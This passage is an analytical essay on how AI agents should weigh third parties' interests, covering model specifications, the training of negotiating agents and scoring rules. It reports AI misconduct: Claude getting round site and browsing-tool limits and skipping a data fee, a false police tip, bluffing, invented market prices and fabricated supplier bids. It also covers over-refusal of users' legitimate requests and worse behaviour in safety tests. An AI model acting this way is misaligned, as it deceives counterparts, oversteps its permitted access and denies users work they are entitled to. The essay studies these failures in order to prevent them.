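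In some cases, Claude got past a site's controls to reach tools or data. In others, it got around limits on its own browsing tool. Those limits restrict the agent itself, so evading them is disobedience rather than pushing a third party too hard. An agent that habitually treats every limit as a problem to solve will probably evade both kinds.

In one case, Claude was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and took data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. By charging a fee, the agency was refusing access to anyone who didn't pay. Claude only had to tell the researcher what the data cost, and the researcher could have paid, found another source or done without.

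In the best-known incident, no person or website had refused the agent anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

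Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the tip couldn't have known that. Anyone could use the form, but only people with information about the case were supposed to, and an agent should be able to infer that from the form's purpose. A developer who lists forbidden actions will always miss some. A broader rule against sending real people anything untrue, or anything they wouldn't want to receive, would have covered this case.

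The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Claude sent it on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police, who heard about it in October, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for this one, but only because the tip went to spam.

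Test incidents like this may not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test improved its behaviour substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened it substantially if it was wrong. An agent may try to get around a restriction if it thinks the restriction is part of a puzzle. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users' agents, but the websites in these incidents were all real, so it is no reassurance to their owners.

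### When the refusal is wrong

An agent that gives up at every refusal would also serve people badly, because some refusals are mistaken and some are unlawful. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents. While the matplotlib story was spreading, he tried to turn the block off and couldn't work out how. The news site Ars Technica then attributed quotations to him that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He guesses that a chatbot couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotes. If so, the chatbot should have told the journalist that it couldn't read the page. The journalist could then have opened it in a browser or emailed Shambaugh, who would probably have been glad to help.

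Companies can also gain from refusing. An insurer that rejects a valid claim or an airline that delays a refund keeps the money if the customer gives up. Customers who are ill, busy or bad with forms give up soonest, and they have the most to gain from an agent that keeps pursuing the claim. The customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled had to take the airline to a tribunal.

Such customers need an agent that asks again. This differs from what Anthropic calls persistence because it leaves the decision with the insurer, whereas a workaround takes it away. Asking again can still become harassment unless the other side owes an answer, a channel for asking is still open, and the agent writes again only when it has a new fact or the other side has missed a deadline.

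| What happened | Is an answer owed? | Is a channel open? | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer rejects a claim, and the policy allows an appeal | Yes | Yes | Appeals with the missing evidence |
| An airline misses its own deadline for deciding on a refund | Yes | Yes | Sends one reminder, then helps the user complain to a regulator |
| The insurer rejects the final appeal | No, it has answered | Not at the insurer | Tells the user about outside complaints bodies and the courts |
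| A maintainer closes a code contribution under a published policy | No | For one comment | Asks once, then stops |
| A stranger ignores a sales message | No | No | Stops |

An agent should limit repeated appeals even when the stakes are high, because a tenth identical letter goes to the same reviewer with the same file and is unlikely to get a different answer. The earlier calculation, which justified a single appeal, doesn't account for this. It would justify dozens of appeals over an expensive operation, since even a one-in-fifty chance of success would be worth a lot. When a great deal depends on the answer, the agent should take the case to somebody who can overrule the insurer.

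Some companies make a subscription easy to start and nearly impossible to cancel online. A customer with a contractual right to cancel doesn't need the company's permission, so the agent doesn't have to treat the obstruction as a refusal. It can send notice to the address in the contract and keep a copy. It should not break into the company's system to cancel the subscription, even if the user is plainly in the right. The agent has heard only the user's side and will sometimes be wrong about who is in the right.

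Persistent agents could also overwhelm the people who hear appeals. Suppose an insurer rejects 10,000 claims a month, one customer in twenty appeals, and each appeal takes half an hour to review. If every customer's agent appeals automatically, the monthly work rises from 250 hours to 5,000, and someone who needs urgent treatment waits behind thousands of hopeless cases. But an insurer that expects customers to appeal has less to gain from rejecting valid claims. Most of that benefit comes from appeals that deserve to succeed, so an agent should appeal when it can point to a specific error in the decision, and otherwise tell its user that the insurer seems to be right.

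## Writing the specification

The limit of one appeal after a refusal, the floors, and the weight on others have no effect until a developer writes them down. A model specification is a document that describes how an AI model should behave. Several AI companies now publish theirs, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

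### What three companies have published

Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be considerate toward third parties, including other people's agents, but need not obey them. It should be courteous to an agent that shows basic courtesy, and it may become suspicious of one that is clearly hostile. A business that builds a product on Claude can change Claude's default behaviour within limits set by Anthropic, and the product's users can change it further within limits set by the business.

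OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its core is a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a way to decide whose instructions apply when the company, a developer and a user disagree. The Spec has also taken outsiders into account from the start. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists benefits and harms to "a broad range of stakeholders" among the things a model should consider, and mentions social norms.

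On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI revised the Spec because models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

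Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, starts from human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code and planned to revise it after a public consultation. Under the code, models must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This would protect a website from an overeager agent only if the rules include the website's own conditions.

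### What these documents leave to the model

Suppose a user would save 20 minutes by moving a call, and the other person would lose 30 minutes rearranging their day. Under OpenAI's value of care, the agent should attend to that person's circumstances. Anthropic wants Claude to use good judgement about other people's interests "where relevant". Under either phrase the agent should consider the other person's 30 minutes, but neither specifies how much weight to give them. An agent could therefore follow either phrase and still make either decision. With λ at 1 it would leave the call alone, and with λ at 0.5 it would count the 30 minutes as 15 and move the call.

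The new Model Spec also gives users more control over side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, the highest in the chain of command, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment by the AI model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

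Users should be free to accept side effects on themselves, such as clutter in their own folders, but not on other people, such as unwanted email in 200 strangers' inboxes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps some firm limits to protect people, but taking two minutes from each of 200 people would probably not violate them. A specification for an agent that deals with outsiders should therefore explicitly bar users from accepting side effects on other people's behalf.

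Under another new rule, the model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz points out that the rule mentions only side effects and should cover all effects. As worded, it might not cover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude had to invent a task and carry it out, so submitting the form was the direct effect of what it set out to do.

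Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", because several reasons support the same answer. In such an example, a user might ask an agent to invent a rival buyer so that a confused pensioner will sell a bicycle for almost nothing. The agent should refuse, but a model can't learn from this whether the reason is the lie, the pensioner's confusion or the price. It learns even less about how to bargain honestly with the same pensioner.

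Pairs of examples that differ in one fact would be more informative. Suppose that moving a call could save the user 20 minutes. The agent asks for the change if the other person would lose 15 minutes, but not if they would lose 25. A developer who writes that pair has to decide roughly what λ is, which may be why such examples are rare.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule can change more of a model's behaviour than its author intended. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. An agent trained never to accept a first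 offer might similarly conclude that other people are opponents, though that is only a guess.

They also say that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to talk a model out of. They think rules make most sense when errors are severe, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. The last condition often holds in bargaining. If a seller's agent knows that the buyer's agent will weigh any hardship it hears about, the seller's agent has a reason to invent some.

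Strangers benefit most from rules because they can't see the agent's instructions, have never met its user, and may get only one message from it. Someone who knows that the agent may send only one reminder will notice if a second arrives, but can't check a promise to be considerate in the same way. Rules can also help the user, since a seller who knows that an agent never invents rival offers has more reason to believe it when it mentions one.

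A friend of the user needs less of that protection, because a friend can call the user and complain. A rule that treats a sister's request to move dinner like a supplier's request to move a delivery would also annoy everyone involved. But an agent may misread the relationship, since four hundred emails with someone could reflect a close friendship or a long dispute over a fence.

A reasonable compromise is to set a firm rule for how much pressure the agent may put on anyone, and let it use judgement to be gentler. Then if the agent misjudges a relationship, the user may lose a little money or convenience, but the other person can't face more pressure than a stranger would. Askell and colleagues similarly recommend that Claude be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more careful.

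### Floors nobody can lower

A specification for a scheduling and purchasing agent could begin with five minimum standards that neither the user nor the business supplying the agent can change.

1. Say nothing false about a checkable fact. Keep the user's limit private if asked to, but never misstate it.
2. If the other side has plainly made a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, point it out before buying.
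3. When somebody with the right to refuse gives a final no, stop. Do not get around it through another account, another person or another agent.
4. Send nothing whose only purpose is to frighten people or wear them down.
5. Treat every message, form and order as reaching a real person, even when the task looks like a test.

The first two go further than the lawyers' rules, which let a lawyer misstate a limit and sometimes stay silent about a mistake. The third borrows from OpenAI's new Model Spec, which prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent can easily hand a job to a second agent that never saw the refusal, and both would then appear to have behaved properly.

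The fourth needs an explanation, or a cautious model will read it too broadly. An agent may tell an airline that the user will complain to the regulator if the refund doesn't arrive by Friday, as long as that's true. The airline may dislike the message, but the purpose is to get the refund.

### The default level and the user's range

The specification then sets the default assertiveness and how far the user can move it.

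| Setting | Default | Toughest choice | Gentlest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on other people's time | 1 | 1, or 0.5 for a business the user is paying | No limit |
| Weight on the other side's money when bargaining | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Counter-proposals before accepting a poor slot or price | 1 | As many as the other side will answer | 0 |
| Reminders after silence | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Time and money need separate weights, because an agent that counted a seller's money as equal to its user's would have no reason to bargain. A weight of 0.2 on the seller's money keeps the agent on the buyer's side without making it stingy. In the earlier bicycle example, where the agent makes a single final offer, that weight raises the best offer from 70 to about 73. The change costs the buyer 0.22 on average and gains the seller 2.11.

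The case for counting the recipient's time equally with the user's is that most people will be both users and recipients. If the recipient's time has a weight of 0.5, an agent will send a request that saves its user 10 minutes and takes the recipient 19. If everybody's agent does this once a day, the average person saves 10 minutes a day and loses 19. With a weight of 1, the agent sends only requests that save more time than they take.

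The agent still takes its users' side, although those paying for it may object that it doesn't. It works only on their errands and never looks for ways to save a stranger's time. A user in a real hurry can also tell the agent that a delay would be unusually harmful today, which changes the estimate of what the user loses but not the weight. Some users will exaggerate, so the agent's record should at least show that they made the claim.

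The principal has only a narrow range of settings for how much of other people's time the agent can take up, because those people had no say in the setting. A car owner shouldn't choose the following distance for the same reason. The range can be wider for businesses, which can cover the cost of answering customers in their prices. It can also be wider for negotiations over money, since a seller can turn down an offer they dislike.

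The counter-proposal is meant to keep the agent from yielding too readily. Without it, an agent that reads a long list of restraints may accept the Friday evening slot just to be safe. Askell and colleagues warn that, from Anthropic's perspective, unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'".

### Changes for different relationships

| The other person | Change from the default |
|---|---|
| The user's employer or manager | Accept any free slot in working hours. Ask the user before declining anything. |
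| A friend or relative | Propose an even split of the gain instead of haggling. |
| A stranger | None. |
| Someone who shows signs of being vulnerable | Explain the terms plainly, set no deadline, and offer time to check with somebody they trust. |

The employer's row makes the agent softer, but evenings and weekends still belong to the user.

For friends, the specification has to require an even split explicitly. Raising the weight on money to 1 would push the final offer in the bicycle example up to 90 and give the seller most of the gain. The agent can't see the friend's limit, but it can estimate a fair price. If a dealer would pay 60 for the bicycle and a shop would charge 100 for a similar one, the agent can suggest 80.

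Vulnerability is the hardest row to apply. The signs should come from the conversation, such as a seller who says they are twelve or keeps misunderstanding what they have agreed to. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive information, and the same caution suits third parties, since an 80-year-old seller may know far more about bicycles than the buyer.

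This row changes how the agent bargains but not the price, partly because people will pretend to qualify for it. If claiming to be ill got a seller an extra 50, many healthy sellers would claim it. A seller who pretends to be confused gets a clearer explanation and another day to think, which does the buyer little harm.

### When to ask the user

- Ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by what the mistake would cost the user or anyone else, comes to more than two minutes.
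- Always ask before breaking a commitment, going over the spending limit, or costing any one person more than 30 minutes.

An interruption takes about two minutes of the user's time. If the agent is 90% sure about a choice and a mistake would waste 30 minutes, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so it should go ahead. This calculation is a crude way to work out which actions depend most on the model's assumptions about the user's intent, which OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to do in an older version of the Model Spec.

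The fixed triggers exist because an agent can be confident and wrong, and because some decisions belong to the user however predictable they are. OpenAI says in a passage of the new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model can help users reflect but shouldn't treat its guess about what they will decide as a decision they have made. An agent that suspects its user would like to be generous to a neighbour should ask before giving the neighbour an extra 20.

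### Disclosure and a record of costs

- Start the first message to anyone new by saying that it comes from an AI agent acting for somebody. The user may stay anonymous, but the agent may not pass as a person.
- For each encounter, record who bore a cost, roughly how large it was, whether they agreed to it, and how they can object. Show the user a weekly total.

Some people will ignore a message from an AI agent, so disclosure will occasionally mean the user doesn't get a reply. But a hall that refuses bookings from agents can't apply that policy if an agent signs its message "Sam" and doesn't say what it is. Disclosure also helps people interpret the message. Someone who gets a cheerful note at three in the morning may feel that they have to answer it if they think a person sent it.

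An entry in the record might read: "Asked 20 venues about Saturday (2 minutes each). One agreed to our request and moved another booking (15 minutes). Total time for others: 55 minutes. Time saved for the user: about 10 hours." Most users have never seen a total of the time others spend on their requests. The agent is estimating time that it took from others itself, so its estimates will probably be too low. Each message should therefore include an easy way for the recipient to correct them.

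### A colleague whose meeting keeps moving

Suppose the user meets a junior colleague every Thursday at three. The user's manager asks for that time, although Friday would also work. The colleague would lose 15 minutes if their meeting moved, the manager would lose 20 by waiting until Friday, and the user doesn't mind either way. The agent has already moved the colleague's meeting in each of the past two weeks.

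Accepting three o'clock would break an existing commitment, so the agent has to ask the user first. The user replies, "Just move it again."

From this point the specification gives a poor answer. The user is entitled to rearrange their own diary, 15 minutes is well below the 30-minute trigger, and the weights favour the manager by 5 minutes, as they will again next week. After ten weeks the colleague will have lost two and a half hours and probably concluded that the meeting doesn't matter. The colleague could object, but junior staff rarely do.

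Applying the 30-minute trigger to one person's total over a month would help. The third move brings the colleague's total to 45 minutes, so the agent would go back to the user and say, "This is the third week running, and your manager can also do Friday. Shall I suggest that?" If the user still wants to move the meeting, the agent should probably do it, but the specification doesn't cover how much to tell the colleague. Under the floor on honesty, the agent can't call the clash unavoidable, but it doesn't have to mention that the manager had offered Friday, which the colleague might want to know.

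### A seller who needs the money tonight

A user wants a type of bicycle that usually sells for 400. Somebody lists one at 250 and adds that they need to sell it tonight because their rent is due tomorrow. The agent could pay 250 or try to negotiate the price down to 200.

Offering 200 doesn't breach any of the floors. The seller hasn't made a mistake, since they chose the price and explained why. The row for vulnerable people seems to apply, but its remedy is to give the person more time, which this seller doesn't have.

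The weight on money doesn't settle whether the agent should haggle either. A discount of 50 is worth 50 to the user and costs the seller 50, which counts as 10 at the default weight, so the agent should haggle. But 50 matters more to a seller who can't pay the rent. If it matters ten times as much, the seller's loss counts as 100 and the agent should pay the asking price of 250. The agent also has to allow for sellers who lie about being unable to pay the rent. With these numbers, it should pay the asking price if more than four in nine such claims are true and haggle otherwise, but nobody can tell it what fraction are true.

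The agent could ask the user, and the triggers would probably lead it to. Asking gets a decision, but two users with the same specification would treat the same seller differently. It seems better to add a rule that the agent never uses a hardship somebody has disclosed as a reason to push their price down. Some sellers will take advantage of this by mentioning rent in every advertisement. In this case, being fooled would cost the user 50 on a bicycle that is still 150 below the usual price.

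The rule shouldn't forbid bargaining altogether. If the same seller had asked for 450, refusing to haggle would probably mean no sale and no rent money. The agent could instead honestly offer 400 and point to what similar bicycles sell for.

It may be hard to tell whether the agent has obeyed the rule. It might offer 200 and mention only a scratch on the frame, when it would have offered 230 to a seller in no hurry. The message would look innocent, and the agent's explanation might not mention the rent. To find out, a developer would have to run the negotiation many times, with and without the sentence about rent, and compare the offers.

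## Training the agent to the specified level

A model already has bargaining habits from earlier training when its developer gives it a specification. The developer has to change those habits, and knowing where they came from helps.

### Where the starting level comes from

The usual explanation for an agent's deference to third parties is that human raters prefer agreeable answers. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a second model learns to predict their ratings and guides the training, and it comes to treat agreement as satisfaction. This makes an assistant agreeable to its user. But when the assistant bargains on the user's behalf, the only other party in the conversation is the seller. *Whatever You Prefer*, a blog post about delegated agents, argues that the seller then gets the deference that should go to the user.

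There is little direct evidence for this. The blog post mentions experiments but gives no data. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call this habit the root cause of agents giving in to a counterpart, but they didn't test the claim. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* calls it only a "candidate" explanation. None of these works reports a convincing test, which would have one model bargain with the same sellers before and after it learned from raters.

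Agents can also be too soft when no raters were involved in their training. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, and the networks were too willing to compromise. A lack of skill may also make agents too soft, as with those in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that made little use of what they knew about the other side.

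An agent that gives in easily may still put little weight on the other side's interests. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of agents in a game where two players forage together and choose how much risk to take. People and agents both moved toward their partners' preferences, but the agents gave less weight to their partners' rewards.

An untuned agent may have a low λ and still concede, because it treats any agreement as a success. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model bargaining over an item listed at $275, with a target price of $209. It opened at its target, which left it no room to bargain, and paid $275. The model has to learn that it can refuse, and lowering its weight on the seller would not teach it that.

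### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to do. Li and Shi read more than 50 failed conversations and wrote seven rules for an agent that represents somebody. One is that the agent should never turn a private limit into a public offer. Another is that it should say "I can't discuss that" rather than "I can't share their medical history", because the second reveals that there is a history to share.

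The effect of the rules varied widely by model. In one run, they cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. Across the nine models that failed least without them, the rules made no statistically clear difference. However, defensive instructions improved results in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, so they are still worth trying first.

The typical failure is too much suspicion. Li and Shi's prompt described the counterpart as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic, and models that already refused too much refused even more with it. Some agents also mistook their own user for the stranger. In 9 of 12 conversations designed to test this, the agent refused a reasonable request from its user, such as help drafting a self-review. Labeling each message to show who the agent was talking to reduced that to 3.

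A prompt also can't supply a skill the model lacks. When Hua and colleagues told their small model to write down what the other side wanted and predict its next move, its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. Training the model instead on examples of a stronger model reasoning this way raised the score to 0.55.

### Example dialogues

To train on examples, a developer collects conversations in which an agent behaves as specified and trains the model to predict what that agent says next. This can change behavior quickly. In Hua and colleagues' study, this training cut the share of messages in which the buyer mentioned its private target price from 53% to 1%, and raised the share of games in which the buyer opened with an offer below that target from 3% to 71%.

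The model can also learn to sound like a good negotiator without having the facts to support its claims. The trained buyer referred to market prices in 30% of its messages, up from 4%, but the game provided no market prices, so it made some of them up. A developer should remove any example in which the speaker cites evidence the agent won't have.

Training on examples can also make an agent softer. In a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, the agent conceded too much in 29% of games after this training, up from 17%. The examples need to include polite refusals and failed negotiations, or the model may learn that every conversation should end in a deal. They could also include pairs that differ in one fact, like those proposed for the specification.

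### Preference training with graders who see both sides

In preference training, a grader compares two possible replies, and the model learns to favour the better one. Suppose a buyer's agent says "I can't go above 80". To tell whether that is true and how much a reply would cost the seller, the grader needs to see each side's private instructions as well as the conversation.

There is little evidence on whether this works for bargaining agents, though it seems an obvious improvement. The closest test is by Li and Shi, who trained a small model to prefer a larger model's replies to its own. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger model had not graded the replies by their effect on both sides, so the result doesn't settle whether this works.

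Graders who can see facts hidden from the agent may judge it unfairly in hindsight. If they know that the seller would have accepted 60, they may mark the agent down for paying 70, although the agent had no way to know. They should use the hidden facts to check claims and count costs, but judge the offer by what the agent knew.

Graders also disagree. Li and Shi's graders agreed perfectly on clear cases but barely more than chance on borderline replies from a small model. With another training method, failures fell from about 48 to 39 out of 108 by one grader's count, while a second grader's count barely changed. A developer should compare two graders before training on either one's preferences.

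### Reinforcement learning in simulated encounters

The most expensive method is to let the agent practise. A developer builds many encounters with a simulated counterpart, has the agent attempt each one several times, and scores the outcomes. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in the better attempts.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* did this with a buyer's agent and 802 products. The agent's score for a purchase was

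(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

when its budget exceeded the seller's cost. It scored 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The agent first learned to open low, then opened so low that sellers walked away. It raised its opening offers for a while, and later lowered them again once it had learned to argue for them. It finished with an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the much larger GPT-5.4, and made deals about as often.

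Other studies trained for different skills. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that learned to probe several buyers and find those who would pay more. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep secrets, after finding that even GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget in a rental negotiation. A second model read each reply and tried to infer the user's private facts. The agent's score was its progress on the task minus half the amount it leaked. Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and progress on the task improved by up to 11.

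Training an agent on one kind of task can make it worse at another. When Hua and colleagues trained their model to schedule meetings, its score for bargaining over Craigslist items fell from 0.32 to 0.17, and its score for negotiating job offers fell from 0.48 to 0.31. A developer who trains an agent to schedule better therefore has to recheck its bargaining.

### What the agent learns from a one-sided score

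An agent trained this way learns to do whatever raises its score. Lewis and colleagues had agents negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls, with each player's values for the items kept private. In one game with a person, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books, then gave up the books as if this were a concession. It got the hats and the full 10 points, and the person got 6.

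Nobody programmed the agent to feign interest in the books. The people in the training conversations were mostly honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom have tried it. Misleading requests became useful once the agent was choosing its words to get a higher score.

The newer agents start from language models that can already argue, and their skills carry over to opponents they haven't practised with, but they still bluff. In one example from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, the buyer had $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne. It offered $30 and told the seller "I can go no higher," and the seller accepted. Hua and colleagues' buyer kept inventing market prices after reinforcement learning, which they call a limitation. Both agents would violate the specification's first floor, the ban on false statements about checkable facts.

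A one-sided score can also count a fault as a success. Against a simulated seller scripted to beg for a higher price, the cologne buyer took about 70% of the gains in its deals, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* attributes the other models' restraint to "artificial empathy". The seller wasn't real, but the training gave the buyer no reason to treat a person in real difficulty any better.

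Anthropic seems to have met a similar problem in a commercial model. Li and Shi quote its account of training Claude Opus 4.7 in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was markedly more honest when working as an agent, but Anthropic also found it "less able to negotiate good deals". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) likewise reports better conduct but worse results in a simulated vending-machine business. Other differences between the two models could explain some of these changes.

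The problem returned after the training was dropped. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model fabricated supplier bids in the same simulation while setting a record average final balance of $11,182.

A developer could keep the bargaining practice and penalise lies. In a simulation, the developer knows the buyer's budget and can check any claim about it. The −1 penalty for exceeding the budget almost eliminated that mistake in the cologne buyer, and a false claim could carry the same penalty. Suppose an honest agent would score 0.7, a successful bluff 0.8, and a detected bluff −1. Bluffing would then lower the agent's average score if the checker caught more than about one bluff in eighteen. However, if the checker only compares numbers, the agent may learn to mislead in vaguer terms, such as "I'm looking at a few others", so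 graders would still have to read some of the conversations.

### How to score the division of 40

An agent that never lies could still try to take all the gains from a deal. In the earlier bicycle example, the seller will accept as little as 60 and the buyer will pay up to 100, which leaves 40 to divide. The table shows how three scoring rules would rate different divisions for the buyer's agent.

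| Buyer gets | Seller gets | Own share only | Own share + 0.5 × other's | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 300 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 400 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 300 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5 on the seller's share, each unit the buyer takes adds 1 to the score and removes 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5, so the agent tries to take all 40. Raising the weight doesn't produce a fair division either. At a weight of exactly 1, every division scores 40, and at any higher weight the agent gives everything away.

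A linear weight is still useful because it discourages wasteful harm. With a weight of 0.5, the agent won't save its principal 5 by costing somebody else 20. The weight also makes the agent more careful about losing deals. If the agent counts only its own share, asking for 30 instead of a certain 20 is worthwhile when the seller is more than 67% likely to agree, and the weight raises that threshold to 86%.

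Maximising the product of the two shares, as the Nash bargaining solution does, suits the specification's rule for friends. A developer who wants the agent to favour its principal slightly can raise the principal's share to the power 0.6 and the other party's to the power 0.4, which moves the peak to 24. Calculating the shares requires both sides' limits, which a developer knows in a simulation but the agent will have to estimate later. Bystanders have no share to multiply, so the developer has to put a weight on their loss instead.

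Some scores that look fair still reward the agent for taking more than a fair share. In three of their games, Hua and colleagues built the score around a reference deal chosen for fairness and efficiency. The score rises fastest near that deal but keeps rising beyond it. If the reference is half of the maximum, going from half to three-quarters adds 0.33 to the score, and taking the rest adds another 0.17. The agent therefore has less reason to risk losing the deal for the last quarter, but it still gains by taking it.

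The calendar score has a different flaw. It gives 0 both for the worst slot when both people are free and for no meeting. The trained agent got its user's favourite slot in 38% of games, up from 16% for a version that had practised only buying, but it scheduled a meeting in only 74% of games, down from 92%. Some of those refusals may have been right, but the score didn't count the harm to the person who had asked for the meeting. A developer should score a missed meeting below a poor slot whenever the user would rather meet at a bad time than not at all.

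### Who the agent practises with

An agent trained on a well-designed score can still negotiate badly if it practises with the wrong partners. Copies of the agent are convenient partners, but they can develop habits that only they understand. Lewis and colleagues found that when both sides kept learning, the agents' language drifted away from ordinary English, so the researchers let only one side learn. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also used a partner that didn't change, partly because agents that adapt to each other can settle into strange strategies.

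An agent trained against a fixed simulated partner learns to press too hard if that partner gives in too easily. Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the simulated partner and reached agreement 94% of the time. It had learned to repeat the same demand in new words until the partner gave way. People often walked away instead, even though that earned them nothing, and agreement fell to 57%. Against people, the tough agent averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the 4.7 of an agent that only imitated them. The people who faced the tough agent averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for those who faced the imitating agent.

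The cologne buyer shows a milder version of this. It made a deal with its practice seller 92% of the time but with an unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller only 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal about 91% of the time with either. The trained buyer still took a larger share of the gains overall, so its principal did well, but some sellers lost a sale that a less demanding buyer would have completed.

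Training only with hostile partners probably makes an agent too distrustful, because an agent that meets only liars has no reason to believe an honest seller. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the extra refusals when Li and Shi's prompt described the counterpart as a stranger using tactics. A sensible mix would include honest partners, stubborn ones and a few cheats, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet. It should also include several counterpart models, since Li and Shi's small agent failed 33 of 108 tests against one model and 49 against another.

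Training an agent to bargain against a copy of itself can help make it fairer if it plays both buyer and seller and its score is the average of its gains in the two roles. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. At a price of 62, the agent gains 38 as the buyer and 2 as the seller. At 80, it gains 20 in each role. The average is 20 either way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing for a better price, and it loses 20 if the deals fail. But an agent that accepts any price would score just as well, so it also needs practice with outside partners who will exploit an agent that concedes too easily. Swapping roles can also reveal whether the agent concedes more in one role than in the other, as some models do when they sell.

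Robots that practise only with copies of themselves can develop private conventions. Two of them could learn to pass each other on the left as easily as on the right, but passing on the left would cause trouble in a hallway where people keep right. *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* (Chu, 2017) describes how MIT engineers dealt with this by training a robot in simulation, rewarding it for passing on the right and penalising it for passing on the left.

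The robot then drove through a busy MIT building for 20 minutes at a time at walking speed, choosing a new velocity every tenth of a second. It mostly kept right, occasionally passed people on the left, and hit nobody. Chu doesn't report how often people had to move out of its way, so we can't tell from the trial whether the robot was too assertive.

A reward for keeping right teaches a robot which side to use, but not how much another person's delay should count. That requires a weight in the reward, which *RACE-SM* later used to train merging cars. A delivery robot would need both, so that it could follow the custom in ordinary encounters and use the weight when the custom doesn't settle what to do. It would also have to learn the local custom, since a robot trained to keep right would get in the way where people keep left.

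## Auditing how the agent treats both sides

Training can leave an agent softer or pushier than its developer intended, so an auditor has to measure the result. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench measures how much an agent gives away but not whether it takes too much, so the auditor has to add a measure for that.

### How SocialReasoning-Bench works

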